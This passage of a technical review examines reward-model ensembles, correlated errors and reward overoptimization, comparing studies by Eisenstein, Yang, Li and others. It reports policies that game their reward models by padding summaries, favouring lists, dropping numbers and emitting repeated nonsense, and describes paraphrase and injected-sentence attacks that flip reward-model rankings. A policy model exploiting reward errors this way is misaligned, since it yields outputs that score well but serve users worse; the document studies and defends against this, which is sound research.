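The measure of damage is a bigger problem. It divides the reward model's score and the true reward by their starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and sums only the positive differences over the run. If a starting value is close to zero, the ratio can become very large. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million. This would happen if the policy answered no problems correctly at the first evaluation and about a third of them later, because the formula would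 then divide by roughly 0.0000001. A negative difference means that true performance grew faster than the reward model's score, yet the paper interprets it as a sign that the reward model was overestimating quality.

The proposed explanation also conflicts with the measurements. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data, which makes the ensemble unreliable. But the three policies had nearly identical entropy (0.81 to 0.82), a measure of how varied their word choices are, and the responses moved closer to the training data as β rose. Their proof shows that entropy rises with β or stays the same, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but most of that increase came between the two lower values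 of β, while most of the reported damage came at the highest value.

A proper test would repeat each run with several seeds, keep the second-stage KL penalty fixed and report plain accuracy. Running it with both the mean and the minimum of the scores would also show whether the minimum, which is more conservative, protects a policy that has already had conservative training.

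## When ensemble members share the same errors

An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and a standard formula shows by how much. Call a member's error its score minus the true quality of the response, with all scores on a common scale. Suppose each of K members has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

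σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

We can split each member's error into a part that all members share and a part specific to that member. The shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the variance. Averaging K members divides the variance of the individual part by K but leaves the shared part unchanged.

Averaging five ensemble members with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single member's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6, five members reduce it only to 68%, twenty-five reduce it to about 62%, and no number of members can reduce it below 60%. Averaging five such members therefore reduces variance about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones.

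Averaging does not reduce a bias that all members share. If every member scores answers with a bulleted list two points too high, their average score is also two points too high.

### Five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each

Most ensembles vary only the random seed of fine-tuning. To test whether that gives enough variety, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. Two tasks used human preference pairs, one on summaries of Reddit posts and the other on helpful dialogue. The third task was the factual consistency of news summaries,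 for which they trained the models to judge whether one text supports another.

The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models differed much more on optimized responses. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave the chosen summaries an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for random ones. Models from the same pretraining run but with a different fine-tuning seed gave the chosen summaries 2.63, which removes about 11% of the apparent gain. Models with a different pretraining seed gave them 2.35, which removes about 24%. Some of the errors that selection exploits evidently come from the pretraining run, so every model fine-tuned from that run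 has them.

As reinforcement learning went on, pairs of reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's summaries, especially with a weak KL penalty. The researchers measured this every 2,000 steps by sampling five summaries per post from the policy and comparing the models' rankings. Agreement was lower between models with different pretraining.

In a 2022 experiment, Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of a dataset. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both started from base models with the same pretraining data. The second model probably shared some of the first one's errors, so the gap between their scores may understate the overoptimization.

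### How much pretraining variety helps

The researchers then built ensembles of five models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. The table shows how often the response with the highest mean score, out of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue answers, beat a response from the starting policy. A larger T5 reward model judged each comparison.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Ensemble, different fine-tuning | Ensemble, different pretraining |
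|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

For summaries at the largest size, varying the ensemble members' pretraining cut the losses by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%, while varying their fine-tuning cut them by about a seventh. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining did about as well on summaries as a single 3-billion-parameter model, and slightly better on dialogue. A developer with that much compute could therefore get a similar result from one larger model instead of pretraining five smaller ones.

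The rule for combining the scores made little difference. The median, which should resist a single faulty member, won 88.9% of comparisons on summaries with the most varied 3-billion-parameter ensemble, slightly less than the mean. This would be expected if several members share most of the remaining errors.

The judge in the table had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data, to compare responses at the largest size. The comparisons confirmed the advantage of pretraining variety for summaries but showed no significant difference between the two types of ensemble for dialogue. Both types beat single models on both tasks.

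The results in reinforcement learning were less consistent. With 770-million-parameter reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the policy's summaries averaged 1.43 under the T5 judge for a single model, 1.56 for an ensemble with different fine-tuning and 2.04 for one with different pretraining. With 3-billion-parameter models, the scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so varying the pretraining added almost nothing when the policy trained on the ensemble's mean, though it still added about 0.2 with the median. With the smallest reward models, even the most varied ensemble led to overoptimization. Evaluation with PaLM 2 also showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the T5 judge, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences does not detect some of the damage.

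### Failures that every member rewarded

The researchers also looked at what the policies had learned to write. The failures they found persisted with 770-million-parameter ensembles whose members had different pretraining, which is the more varied type of ensemble.

- In the dialogue data, about 8% of responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone.
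- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The amount of text that the summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. A summary without figures can't get a figure wrong. Ensembles brought little improvement on this task, probably because every member rewarded the same simple strategy.

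The lists are the most troubling case because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so a developer who checked the preference data for a bias toward lists would have found none. The paper does not explain why the models favored lists.

The members gave these responses similar scores because they had all extended the same trend beyond the data. Suppose the training summaries have up to 200 characters, and longer ones really are better. Five reward models learn to add 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 points for each extra 100 characters. A policy then pads a 200-character summary to 300 characters. If the members gave the original the same score, every rule for combining their scores favors the padded version, since the minimum rises by 0.9 points and the mean by 1 point, from which a penalty of half the variance subtracts only 0.0025.

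Ensemble members tend to disagree where the training labels conflict, because small differences between runs then change the prediction. Far from the training data, there are no conflicting labels to cause disagreement, and models with the same architecture, loss and data often extrapolate in the same direction. Their agreement there comes from this shared setup, so it isn't evidence that their predictions are correct.

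### Why simulated labels gave better results

Coste and colleagues found that conservative ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. They used a gold reward model both to provide the labels and to evaluate the results. If that model gave long answers higher scores, a policy that wrote longer answers would count as better, and a length bias shared by every proxy would not count as an error. Human preference data contain shortcuts of this kind, and Eisenstein and colleagues could detect their effects by measuring length and format directly.

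Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy for longer, for 20,000 steps (roughly to convergence) compared with 3,000 in most of the earlier PPO runs. A longer run gives the policy more chances to find errors that all the members share. Simulated studies still show how well an ensemble cancels the random errors of individual members, but they probably overestimate how well it will work with human labels.

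### An earlier warning about ensemble uncertainty

Gleave and Irving (2022) suspected, more than a year before either of these studies, that fine-tuning one pretrained model produces ensemble members that are too similar. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, they gave each member a new random scoring layer and a random half of the comparisons, then tested whether they could use disagreement among the members to find new comparisons worth labeling.

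The reward models had 417 million parameters and were trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step, the method requested a label for whichever of 16 unlabeled pairs the ensemble members disagreed on most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

This could have happened because all the pairs were about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels sampled from it. They then compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which they describe as explaining about 13% of the variance in error. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated,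 so it was right about as often as it predicted, but disagreement only weakly indicated which predictions were wrong.

Giving the members different halves of the data made no significant difference. The experiments covered only summarization, and the researchers note that random selection may be hard to beat on such a narrow task. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about sending high-disagreement responses to human labelers. Doing so may still be worthwhile for responses from an optimized policy, where the errors are larger. But a developer should also label some random responses and check that the selected ones contain more errors.

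### Convergence to the members' mean reward

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each ensemble member is an independent draw from the reward models that a training procedure could produce. Averaging over all those possible models gives a "mean reward" for every response. The paper's theorem concerns the policy that exactly maximizes the ensemble's average score minus a KL penalty. As the number of members, K, grows, the true quality of this policy approaches that of the policy optimized for the mean reward, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

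The proof has two steps. First, if two reward functions give similar scores to the starting model's responses, the policies optimized for them have similar true quality. Second, the average of K independent draws typically differs from the mean reward by an amount proportional to 1/√K, so halving the difference takes four times as many members.

If the mean reward equals true quality, a large enough ensemble removes reward hacking. If it does not, the ensemble converges just as reliably to the wrong policy. (The printed proof covers only the unbiased case, but the same steps work for the biased one.)

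The mean reward averages over whatever varies between ensemble members. If members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, they share one pretrained model, and the mean keeps that model's peculiarities. If they differ in their pretraining seeds, those peculiarities average out as well, which fits the higher win rates that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Flaws in a shared preference dataset remain in both cases.

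The theorem is little help in choosing an ensemble's size because its constant can be enormous. For scores between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient β, the constant is at most e^(2/β)/β. This bound is 7.4 at β = 1 but almost 5 billion at β = 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the KL penalty is weak, which is when overoptimization is most likely. The theorem also assumes an exactly optimal policy. In the paper's experiments, best-of-n sampling came close to the theoretical optimum, but PPO and two other training methods fell well short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test any ensembles.

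### What disagreement cannot measure

Afrin and Shihab start from the correlated-error formula and separate the error that survives averaging from the error that shows up as disagreement. For members with equal error variance and no differences in their average score on a prompt, the two always add up to the variance of a single member. For five members, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left in the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
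|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 56% | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 68% | 32% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 8% | 1.1 |

As members share more of their errors, the ensemble's average gets worse and its members disagree less. A developer who treats low disagreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the worst of these four ensembles most.

No calculation on the scores of an ensemble's members can reveal an error they all share. Suppose all five members of an ensemble score one answer 3 points above another. The first answer may really be 3 points better, or the two may be equally good and every member may overrate the first by 3 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence about the answers' quality can distinguish them.

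A further result limits the damage in best-of-n sampling. If v is the error variance of the average score, the selected response is overrated by at most

√(2 v log n)

on average, apart from any constant that the ensemble adds to every answer to the prompt. For members with an error variance of 1 and n = 100, the limit is 3.0 points for a single model and 2.5 for five models with a correlation of 0.6. For five independent models it is 1.4. The loss of quality compared with the best of the n responses is at most twice as large.

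These limits assume that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Reward models could easily violate this assumption on strange responses. The basic result also requires the responses to come from a fixed distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend it to adaptive searches, but only if extreme errors remain just as rare after each step. They state that the extension doesn't cover training a policy against the ensemble.

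Using different model families evidently does not guarantee different errors. In an audit of real reward models, an ensemble of four from three model families was worth only about 1.5 independent members. The audit cites a similar finding by Kohli (2026), in which nine language model judges from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.

The figure of 1.5 may be too low. The audit measured errors against another reward model, and when that reference is wrong about a response, all four members appear to be wrong in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the ensemble's errors against two references whose own errors are independent. The covariance between the two sets of measured errors then equals the true error variance, because the references' own errors cancel. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a noisy single reference gave an estimate as high as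 1.63, while two references gave about 0.62. Good references are hard to find in practice. Two reward models they considered had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Making the members more different

At a correlation of 0.6, adding members soon stops helping, so effort is better spent on lowering the correlation. A developer who can't pretrain several models can start from several public ones. Eisenstein and colleagues also released their 15 pretrained T5 models, though these are small and old by current standards.

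The choice of starting model also affects accuracy. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward model uncertainty, found that model size and initialization had the largest effects, and that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with models already tuned for reward modeling. But if all the ensemble members start from the same tuned model, they inherit its errors. Starting from several tuned models with different origins might give both accuracy and variety, provided those models were not trained on the same preference data.

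A less accurate member can be worth adding if its errors are different. Suppose the current reward model has an error variance of 1. Averaging it with an equally good model reduces the variance to 0.95 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging it with a worse model, with an error variance of 1.3, reduces the variance to 0.75 if the correlation is 0.3.

Varying the pretraining doesn't remove shortcuts that every run learns from the same labels. To address those, the members need different training data, such as preferences from another group of raters or pairs in which the longer answer is worse. One member could also be something other than a preference model, such as a program that runs code against tests. None of these experiments measures how much such changes lower the correlation between members' errors, so a developer would have to measure it.

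### Measuring diversity on the policy's outputs

The check should use responses from the optimized policy, since members that differ on ordinary responses may still share the errors that the policy exploits. The following procedure takes 800 human judgments:

1. Sample two responses to each of 400 prompts from a policy trained against the ensemble.
2. Have two people judge each pair independently, without seeing the scores, and keep the pairs on which they agree.
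3. Count the pairs that every member ranks wrongly.
4. Compare that number with the one expected from independent errors, found by multiplying the members' error rates.

If each of five ensemble members is wrong on 30% of the pairs, independent errors would make all five wrong on only 0.24%, or about one pair in 400. Finding forty such pairs in 400 would mean that the members share many errors. A second rater is important because a human mistake makes every correct member look wrong. If a rater errs on 15% of pairs, five perfect reward models would appear unanimously wrong on 15% of them. With two raters who err independently, this falls to about 3% of the pairs they agree on. Raters who share a bias would still distort the results.

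Some unanimous errors will be near ties, where the members' margins are small and the mistake does little harm. These can be set aside by counting only confident errors, which *RewardUQ* defines as errors where the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Each response's interval is its mean score plus or minus a multiple of the members' standard deviation. A penalty on disagreement is least likely to prevent confident errors.

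Reading the confident errors side by side will often reveal a common feature, such as length, lists or copied text. The developer can then track that feature during policy training, without further human judgments, and compare it with its range in the preference data. If it moves far outside that range, the ensemble's agreement on the affected responses is weak evidence that their scores are correct, and collecting new labels on them is more useful than adding another ensemble member.

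## How the methods compare on unfamiliar data

Most papers on these techniques compare one new method with plain Bradley-Terry training and little else. Yang and colleagues tested several methods on the same data with the same base models, using the others as baselines for their own method, GRM. GRM regularizes a reward model's hidden states by keeping its text-generation head.

### Five methods on the same data

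The reward models were based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and trained on either 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of public preference data. The margin loss required a wider margin when the dataset's ratings of the two answers were further apart. Label smoothing used a rate of 0.1, and the ensemble averaged the scores of three models trained with different random seeds.

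The held-out test had 8,000 pairs from the same source as the training data. The two unfamiliar tests were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgments of chatbots' answers to MT-Bench questions. Each entry gives two percentages of pairs ranked correctly, the first after training on 40,000 pairs and the second after training on 400,000.

| Method | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench judgments |
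|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 68.8 / 72.1 | 70.3 / 73.4 | 69.1 / 71.2 |
| Frozen pretrained layers | 63.9 / 63.8 | 68.6 / 66.4 | 68.2 / 69.5 |
| Margin loss | 69.6 / 72.0 | 69.8 / 75.0 | 71.0 / 72.6 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 / 71.5 | 68.8 / 72.1 | 71.9 / 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 / 72.8 | 72.2 / 76.8 | 71.1 / 73.7 |
| GRM | 71.5 / 73.2 | 78.7 / 79.8 | 73.0 / 73.4 |

GRM did best in every column except the last, where the ensemble was 0.3 points ahead. On both unfamiliar tests, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the plain model trained on ten times as many.

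The tables have no error bars, but the noise can be roughly estimated by assuming that one of two models is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the test pairs. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is then about √(0.2/n) for n pairs. To be significant at the 95% level, a difference has to exceed about 1.0 percentage point on the held-out pairs, 1.5 on the roughly 3,300 MT-Bench judgments and 5.9 on HHH-Alignment, which has only about 220 comparisons.

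GRM's gains over the plain model pass this test in all six columns, though its held-out gain of 1.1 points with 400,000 pairs barely passes. The ensemble's gains pass on MT-Bench at both training sizes and barely pass on held-out pairs with 40,000 training pairs. Its gain of 3.4 points on HHH-Alignment amounts to seven or eight comparisons. Margin loss and label smoothing each pass only on MT-Bench with 40,000 pairs, and label smoothing was otherwise no better than plain training.

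This estimate covers only the noise from the choice of test pairs. Retraining the same model with another seed adds more, and the label smoothing row may show how much. The formula printed in the paper only rescales the ordinary loss, and AdamW takes nearly the same steps whatever the scale of the loss. If the code followed that formula, the row is effectively a second run of the plain model, and two such runs would differ by as much as 2.8 points on MT-Bench, more than GRM's gain there with 400,000 pairs.

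Consistency across tests is therefore better evidence than any single difference. Yang and colleagues also scored the models on RewardBench, along with a second set of models based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, giving ten comparisons with the plain model for each method. GRM and the ensemble did better than the plain model in all ten. Margin loss did better in six and worse in four. Label smoothing did better in three, worse in five and tied in two. The ten comparisons come from only four training setups, so they are not independent, but the contrast between methods is still clear.

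The RewardBench averages need careful interpretation because the gains depended on the category and the amount of training data. With Mistral and 40,000 pairs, GRM raised the average from 68.2 to 78.4, and more than half of that gain came from the reasoning category. Reasoning scores ranged from 43.6 with margin loss to 82.5 with a version of GRM that has a linear reward head. Label smoothing raised the average to 72.1 but lowered safety accuracy from 74.7 to 67.5. With 400,000 pairs, the default GRM gained only 1.3 points over plain training.

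GRM may also have had an advantage in tuning. The paper compares values of GRM's coefficient α by their accuracy on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, which are also the unfamiliar test sets, while label smoothing had one fixed rate. A fair ranking would require tuning every method on one unfamiliar dataset and testing it on another.

### Later studies with the same baselines

Several later papers include similar tables, but some repeat the old numbers without new training runs. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the rows for the five simpler methods match those of Yang and colleagues exactly. The GRM row differs, with a score of 75.1 on HHH-Alignment after training on 40,000 pairs, compared with 78.7 in Yang and colleagues' table.

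Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) say in *APLOT* that they took their baselines from the earlier paper. Their method also uses an adaptive margin, which is larger when a pair's answers are similar and get similar scores. With 40,000 training pairs, it scored 81.3 on HHH-Alignment and 75.2 on MT-Bench, higher than GRM. However, the new model and the copied baselines were trained with different code, and the held-out test had 1,000 pairs instead of 8,000. One of the copied RewardBench rows is also for a model trained on 400,000 pairs. The printed formula keeps each margin below 1/N in a batch of N pairs, which would be too small to matter, so the code presumably rescales it.

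Wang and colleagues retrained the baselines on 400,000 pairs, using two sizes of Llama, in their work on the generative reward model GRAM (unrelated to GRM). Here "regularized" means hidden-state regularization with a text-generation loss.

| Model | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, plain | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, regularized | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
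| 3 billion parameters, plain | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3 billion parameters, regularized | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |

On all three tests, regularization helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. The harm was close to the noise level, but the smaller model's results clearly don't reproduce the gains that Yang and colleagues found with a 2-billion-parameter model. A coefficient that suits one base model may be too strong for another, so a developer should tune it again after changing models.

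Wang and colleagues tried label smoothing only on generative reward models, which read both answers and name the better one. Without their extra pretraining step, smoothing changed accuracy by about one point or less on every test. Switching from an ordinary reward model to a generative one made a larger difference. At 8 billion parameters, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 74.1 to 80.0 but lowered held-out accuracy from 69.3 to 66.8. A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the model that generalized worse.

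### Losing accuracy and losing calibration

Unfamiliar data can also hurt a reward model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence here is the sigmoid of the absolute margin, and a well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration when the prompts, the responses or both became unfamiliar.

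They sorted the test pairs into ten bins by confidence and computed

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

A public reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, judged summaries. The distribution shift came from machine-translating the English posts or summaries into French, Spanish and German. The last column below is the accuracy plus the calibration error, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident in every bin.

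| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by two points and confidence by more, so calibration improved. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but barely changed confidence. Policy optimization also changes the responses while the prompts stay familiar, which is the more dangerous of the two shifts.

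Dividing all the scores by a constant can correct overconfidence on familiar data, but a constant that matched confidence to accuracy on the English pairs would probably have left the model about five points too confident on translated responses.

LeVine and colleagues then varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. When they scrambled the responses lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence. Under heavy scrambling, confidence collapsed too, and calibration became better than on ordinary text. A reward model that is well calibrated on nonsense may therefore still be poorly calibrated on fluent answers that differ only moderately from the training data.

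Even random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the reward model judged many summaries with little regard to the post. A reader can often tell which of two summaries is more clumsily written without reading the original, so accuracy on other tasks may depend more on the prompt. The study covers one small model and one task, and translation errors may have changed which summary was better.

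### Random noise and variation between runs

The failures in these experiments have three main causes: random noise in the labels, variation between training runs, and shortcuts that every run learns. A technique can remove one of these causes without affecting the others.

Label smoothing is designed to handle random label noise, but the evidence that it helps on unfamiliar data is weak. Li and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in a set of 20,000 pairs and retrained several baselines. Label smoothing raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 72.9 to 76.6 but lowered it on MT-Bench from 72.7 to 71.3. A simple penalty that pushes up the scores of preferred answers was more accurate on both, reaching 79.2 and 75.1. The same kind of penalty had made almost no difference in earlier experiments by Yang and colleagues, who used 40,000 uncorrupted pairs. The penalty may help only when labels are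 noisy, or the later gain may be partly luck.

The evidence for weight averaging is better, since the averaged models of Ramé and colleagues matched fewer of the reversed labels.

Variation between runs can be large even when training changes very little of the model. The ten reward models that disagreed widely in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues had only 2,048 trained weights each. In the tables by Yang and colleagues, the members of each three-model ensemble differed only in their seeds. The ten small improvements from these ensembles are therefore what we would expect if ensembles reduce variation between runs.

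GRM does not clearly belong to either group because it is designed to preserve general features from pretraining, which could limit both the memorizing of wrong labels and the reliance on quirks of a small dataset. Its larger advantage with 40,000 pairs supports this explanation.

An example from the same paper shows where combining runs fails. After PPO training against the minimum of three reward models' scores, the policy answered a question about flying a kite by repeating the same nonsense words. Unless training broke down for some other reason, all three models must have scored the nonsense highly.

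### Shortcuts that every run learns

Combining runs does not remove shortcuts that the runs share, such as length and formatting. Label smoothing does not remove them either, because it does not change which features predict the labels.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, try to find the pairs that teach these shortcuts. For each preferred answer, they use fixed rules to create altered versions with the same content, for example by removing headings and bullet points, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. During training, the current reward model scores these versions, and the method computes

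sensitivity = average change in the margin + μ × share of versions that reverse the ranking

weight of the pair = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where μ sets the extra penalty for a reversal. If removing the formatting changes a pair's margin by 0.2 and shortening the answer changes it by 0.4, with no reversal, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the pair keeps 70% of its weight. Pairs that the model ranks mainly by style thus count for less in the Bradley-Terry loss. The first 5% of training uses the ordinary loss, because the model has not yet learned any shortcuts to measure.

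The clearest results are on the Hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. With ordinary training, a 4-billion-parameter model ranked only 41.3% of these pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, despite three common safeguards against overfitting (a single epoch, low-rank adapters and dropout). DynaCF raised its accuracy to 50.0%, and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.4%. On easy pairs, accuracy stayed at about 91% for the smaller model and 90% for the larger one.

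This is a substantial gain, but the smaller model still did no better than chance when style favored the worse response. On RewardBench 2, which covers many other kinds of error, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger gained 0.1.

The smaller model scored 69.0 overall on RM-Bench with ordinary training. Computing the weights once before training lowered the score to 66.4, but updating them throughout training raised it to 73.1. Using the altered answers as additional training pairs lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9 to 74.4 or 73.8, depending on how much weight the extra pairs had. The full method reduced training throughput by 10% to 12%.

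The sensitivity depends on the scale of the scores. As margins grow during training, the same reliance on formatting produces a higher sensitivity, so pairs with wide margins tend to lose weight whatever the reason for those margins. A control that reduced the weight of pairs based on margin alone would show how much of the gain comes from detecting style. The rules cover only known shortcuts in preferred answers, and they may suppress useful labels when the prompt asks for particular formatting, such as a table.

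### Rankings that flip when the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for wording changes that reverse a correct ranking of two answers. At each step, it finds the five places in each answer that most affect the score and has GPT-4o rewrite them without changing the meaning. It repeats this until the ranking flips, up to 15 times. A second attack adds a sentence to each answer, such as a warning that the better one may be misleading and an assurance that the worse one is safe.

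A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still change its rankings when the text is reworded. One of the reward models, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, scored 87.0 on RewardBench 2, but on harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, paraphrasing reversed 41.0% of its correct rankings and added sentences reversed 36.0%. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained for safety, paraphrasing reversed 53.2% and added sentences reversed 76.0%.

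These are worst cases, since the search targets the weakest point in each pair, and ordinary paraphrases would flip far fewer rankings. Some of the edits may also have changed which answer was better. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the meaning, but people might still change their preference, and a warning that an answer is misleading arguably makes it worse. The Skywork model ranked only 61.9% of the original pairs correctly, so many of its correct rankings probably had small margins that were easy to reverse.

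The paper also tests a way to correct the reward model's scores without retraining it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal representations into many features, is used for this. Only a few features are active at once, and they serve as inputs for a small correction to each score. For the Skywork model, the correction restored 81.3% of the rankings reversed by added sentences, but only 20.5% of those reversed by paraphrasing, which spreads small changes throughout an answer. The share restored for added sentences fell to 68.7% when the sentences were unlike those used to train the correction.

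Neither of these 2026 studies tests GRM or label smoothing directly. Li and colleagues list RM-Bench results for public reward models, including one trained with GRM on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. It averaged 68.2, while five ordinary reward models in the same list scored between 68.3 and 70.1. Hidden-state regularization has no visible advantage in these results, but this is weak evidence because the models' training data differed.

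### Gains by type of shift

The table gives changes in percentage points of accuracy relative to plain training, except in the last row.

| Technique | Shift tested | Size of gain | Model scale (parameters) | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | HHH-Alignment; MT-Bench | +1.6; +1.4 | 2 billion | 2024, Yang and colleagues |
| Label smoothing | HHH-Alignment; MT-Bench | −1.3; 0.0 | 2 billion | 2024, Yang and colleagues |
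| Ensemble of three | HHH-Alignment; MT-Bench | +3.4; +2.5 | 2 billion | 2024, Yang and colleagues |
| Hidden-state regularization | HHH-Alignment; MT-Bench | +6.4; +2.2 | 2 billion | 2024, Yang and colleagues |
| Hidden-state regularization | RewardBench; HHH-Alignment | +3.3; +3.7 | 8 billion | 2025, Wang and colleagues |
| Hidden-state regularization | RewardBench; HHH-Alignment | −1.6; −3.7 | 3 billion | 2025, Wang and colleagues |
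| Optimal-transport margin | HHH-Alignment; MT-Bench | +11.0; +6.1, against copied baselines | 2 billion | 2025, Li and colleagues |
| Counterfactual reweighting | Misleading style (RM-Bench Hard) | +8.7; +4.6 | 4 billion; 8 billion | 2026, Liu and colleagues |
| Sparse-feature correction | Paraphrases; added sentences | Restores 20.5%; 81.3% of reversed rankings | 8 billion | 2026, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* |

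The rows for Yang and colleagues show results from training on 400,000 pairs, and the row for Li and colleagues shows results from training on 40,000. The largest gains come from the narrowest tests or the weakest comparisons, so ranking the techniques by size of gain would be misleading.

The techniques address different failures, so their gains might add up, but none of these studies trained an ensemble of GRM models or combined GRM with counterfactual reweighting. A developer with enough compute could train three GRM models and compare their average with a single model on MT-Bench and RM-Bench Hard. If the average did better only on MT-Bench, that would suggest that the ensemble had reduced variation between runs but left the style shortcut in place.

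## Deciding when a reward model is ready to use

A reward model can rank held-out pairs well and still lead to a bad policy when used for training, so a developer needs several kinds of test. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least compute, because a model that fails them doesn't need the others. The computing times below come from Malik and colleagues and are for models with about 8 billion parameters.

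| Test | Main cost | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy and calibration | Minutes of computing | Memorization, overconfidence |
| New sources, such as public benchmarks | About 8 minutes for RewardBench 2 | Reliance on quirks of the training data |
| Freshly labeled policy outputs | About 1,000 pairs, each judged by two people | Errors on text the policy actually writes |
| Best-of-n sampling | 16 or more answers per prompt, and a way to check the chosen ones | Bad answers with very high scores |
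| Short reinforcement learning run | Up to hundreds of GPU-hours, and human judgments | Errors that appear only under sustained optimization |

Each full PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. This was twelve times the compute used to train a reward model for one epoch.

### From held-out pairs to policy outputs

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. But accuracy fell on pairs where both answers scored high, partly because good answers are harder to tell apart and partly because the training data contained few of them. Training moves a policy toward high-scoring answers, so a developer should check calibration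 separately on the highest-scoring tenth of answers.

Comparisons from new sources can expose errors that held-out pairs don't contain. On HHH-Alignment, the largest reward model of Bai and colleagues was right 86% of the time, above the average human score of 75%, but it was confidently wrong on three comparisons, all involving honesty. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The reward model strongly preferred a fluent explanation with wrong numbers of electors to an answer in which the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. A benchmark average hides such cases, so the most confident mistakes are worth reading individually.

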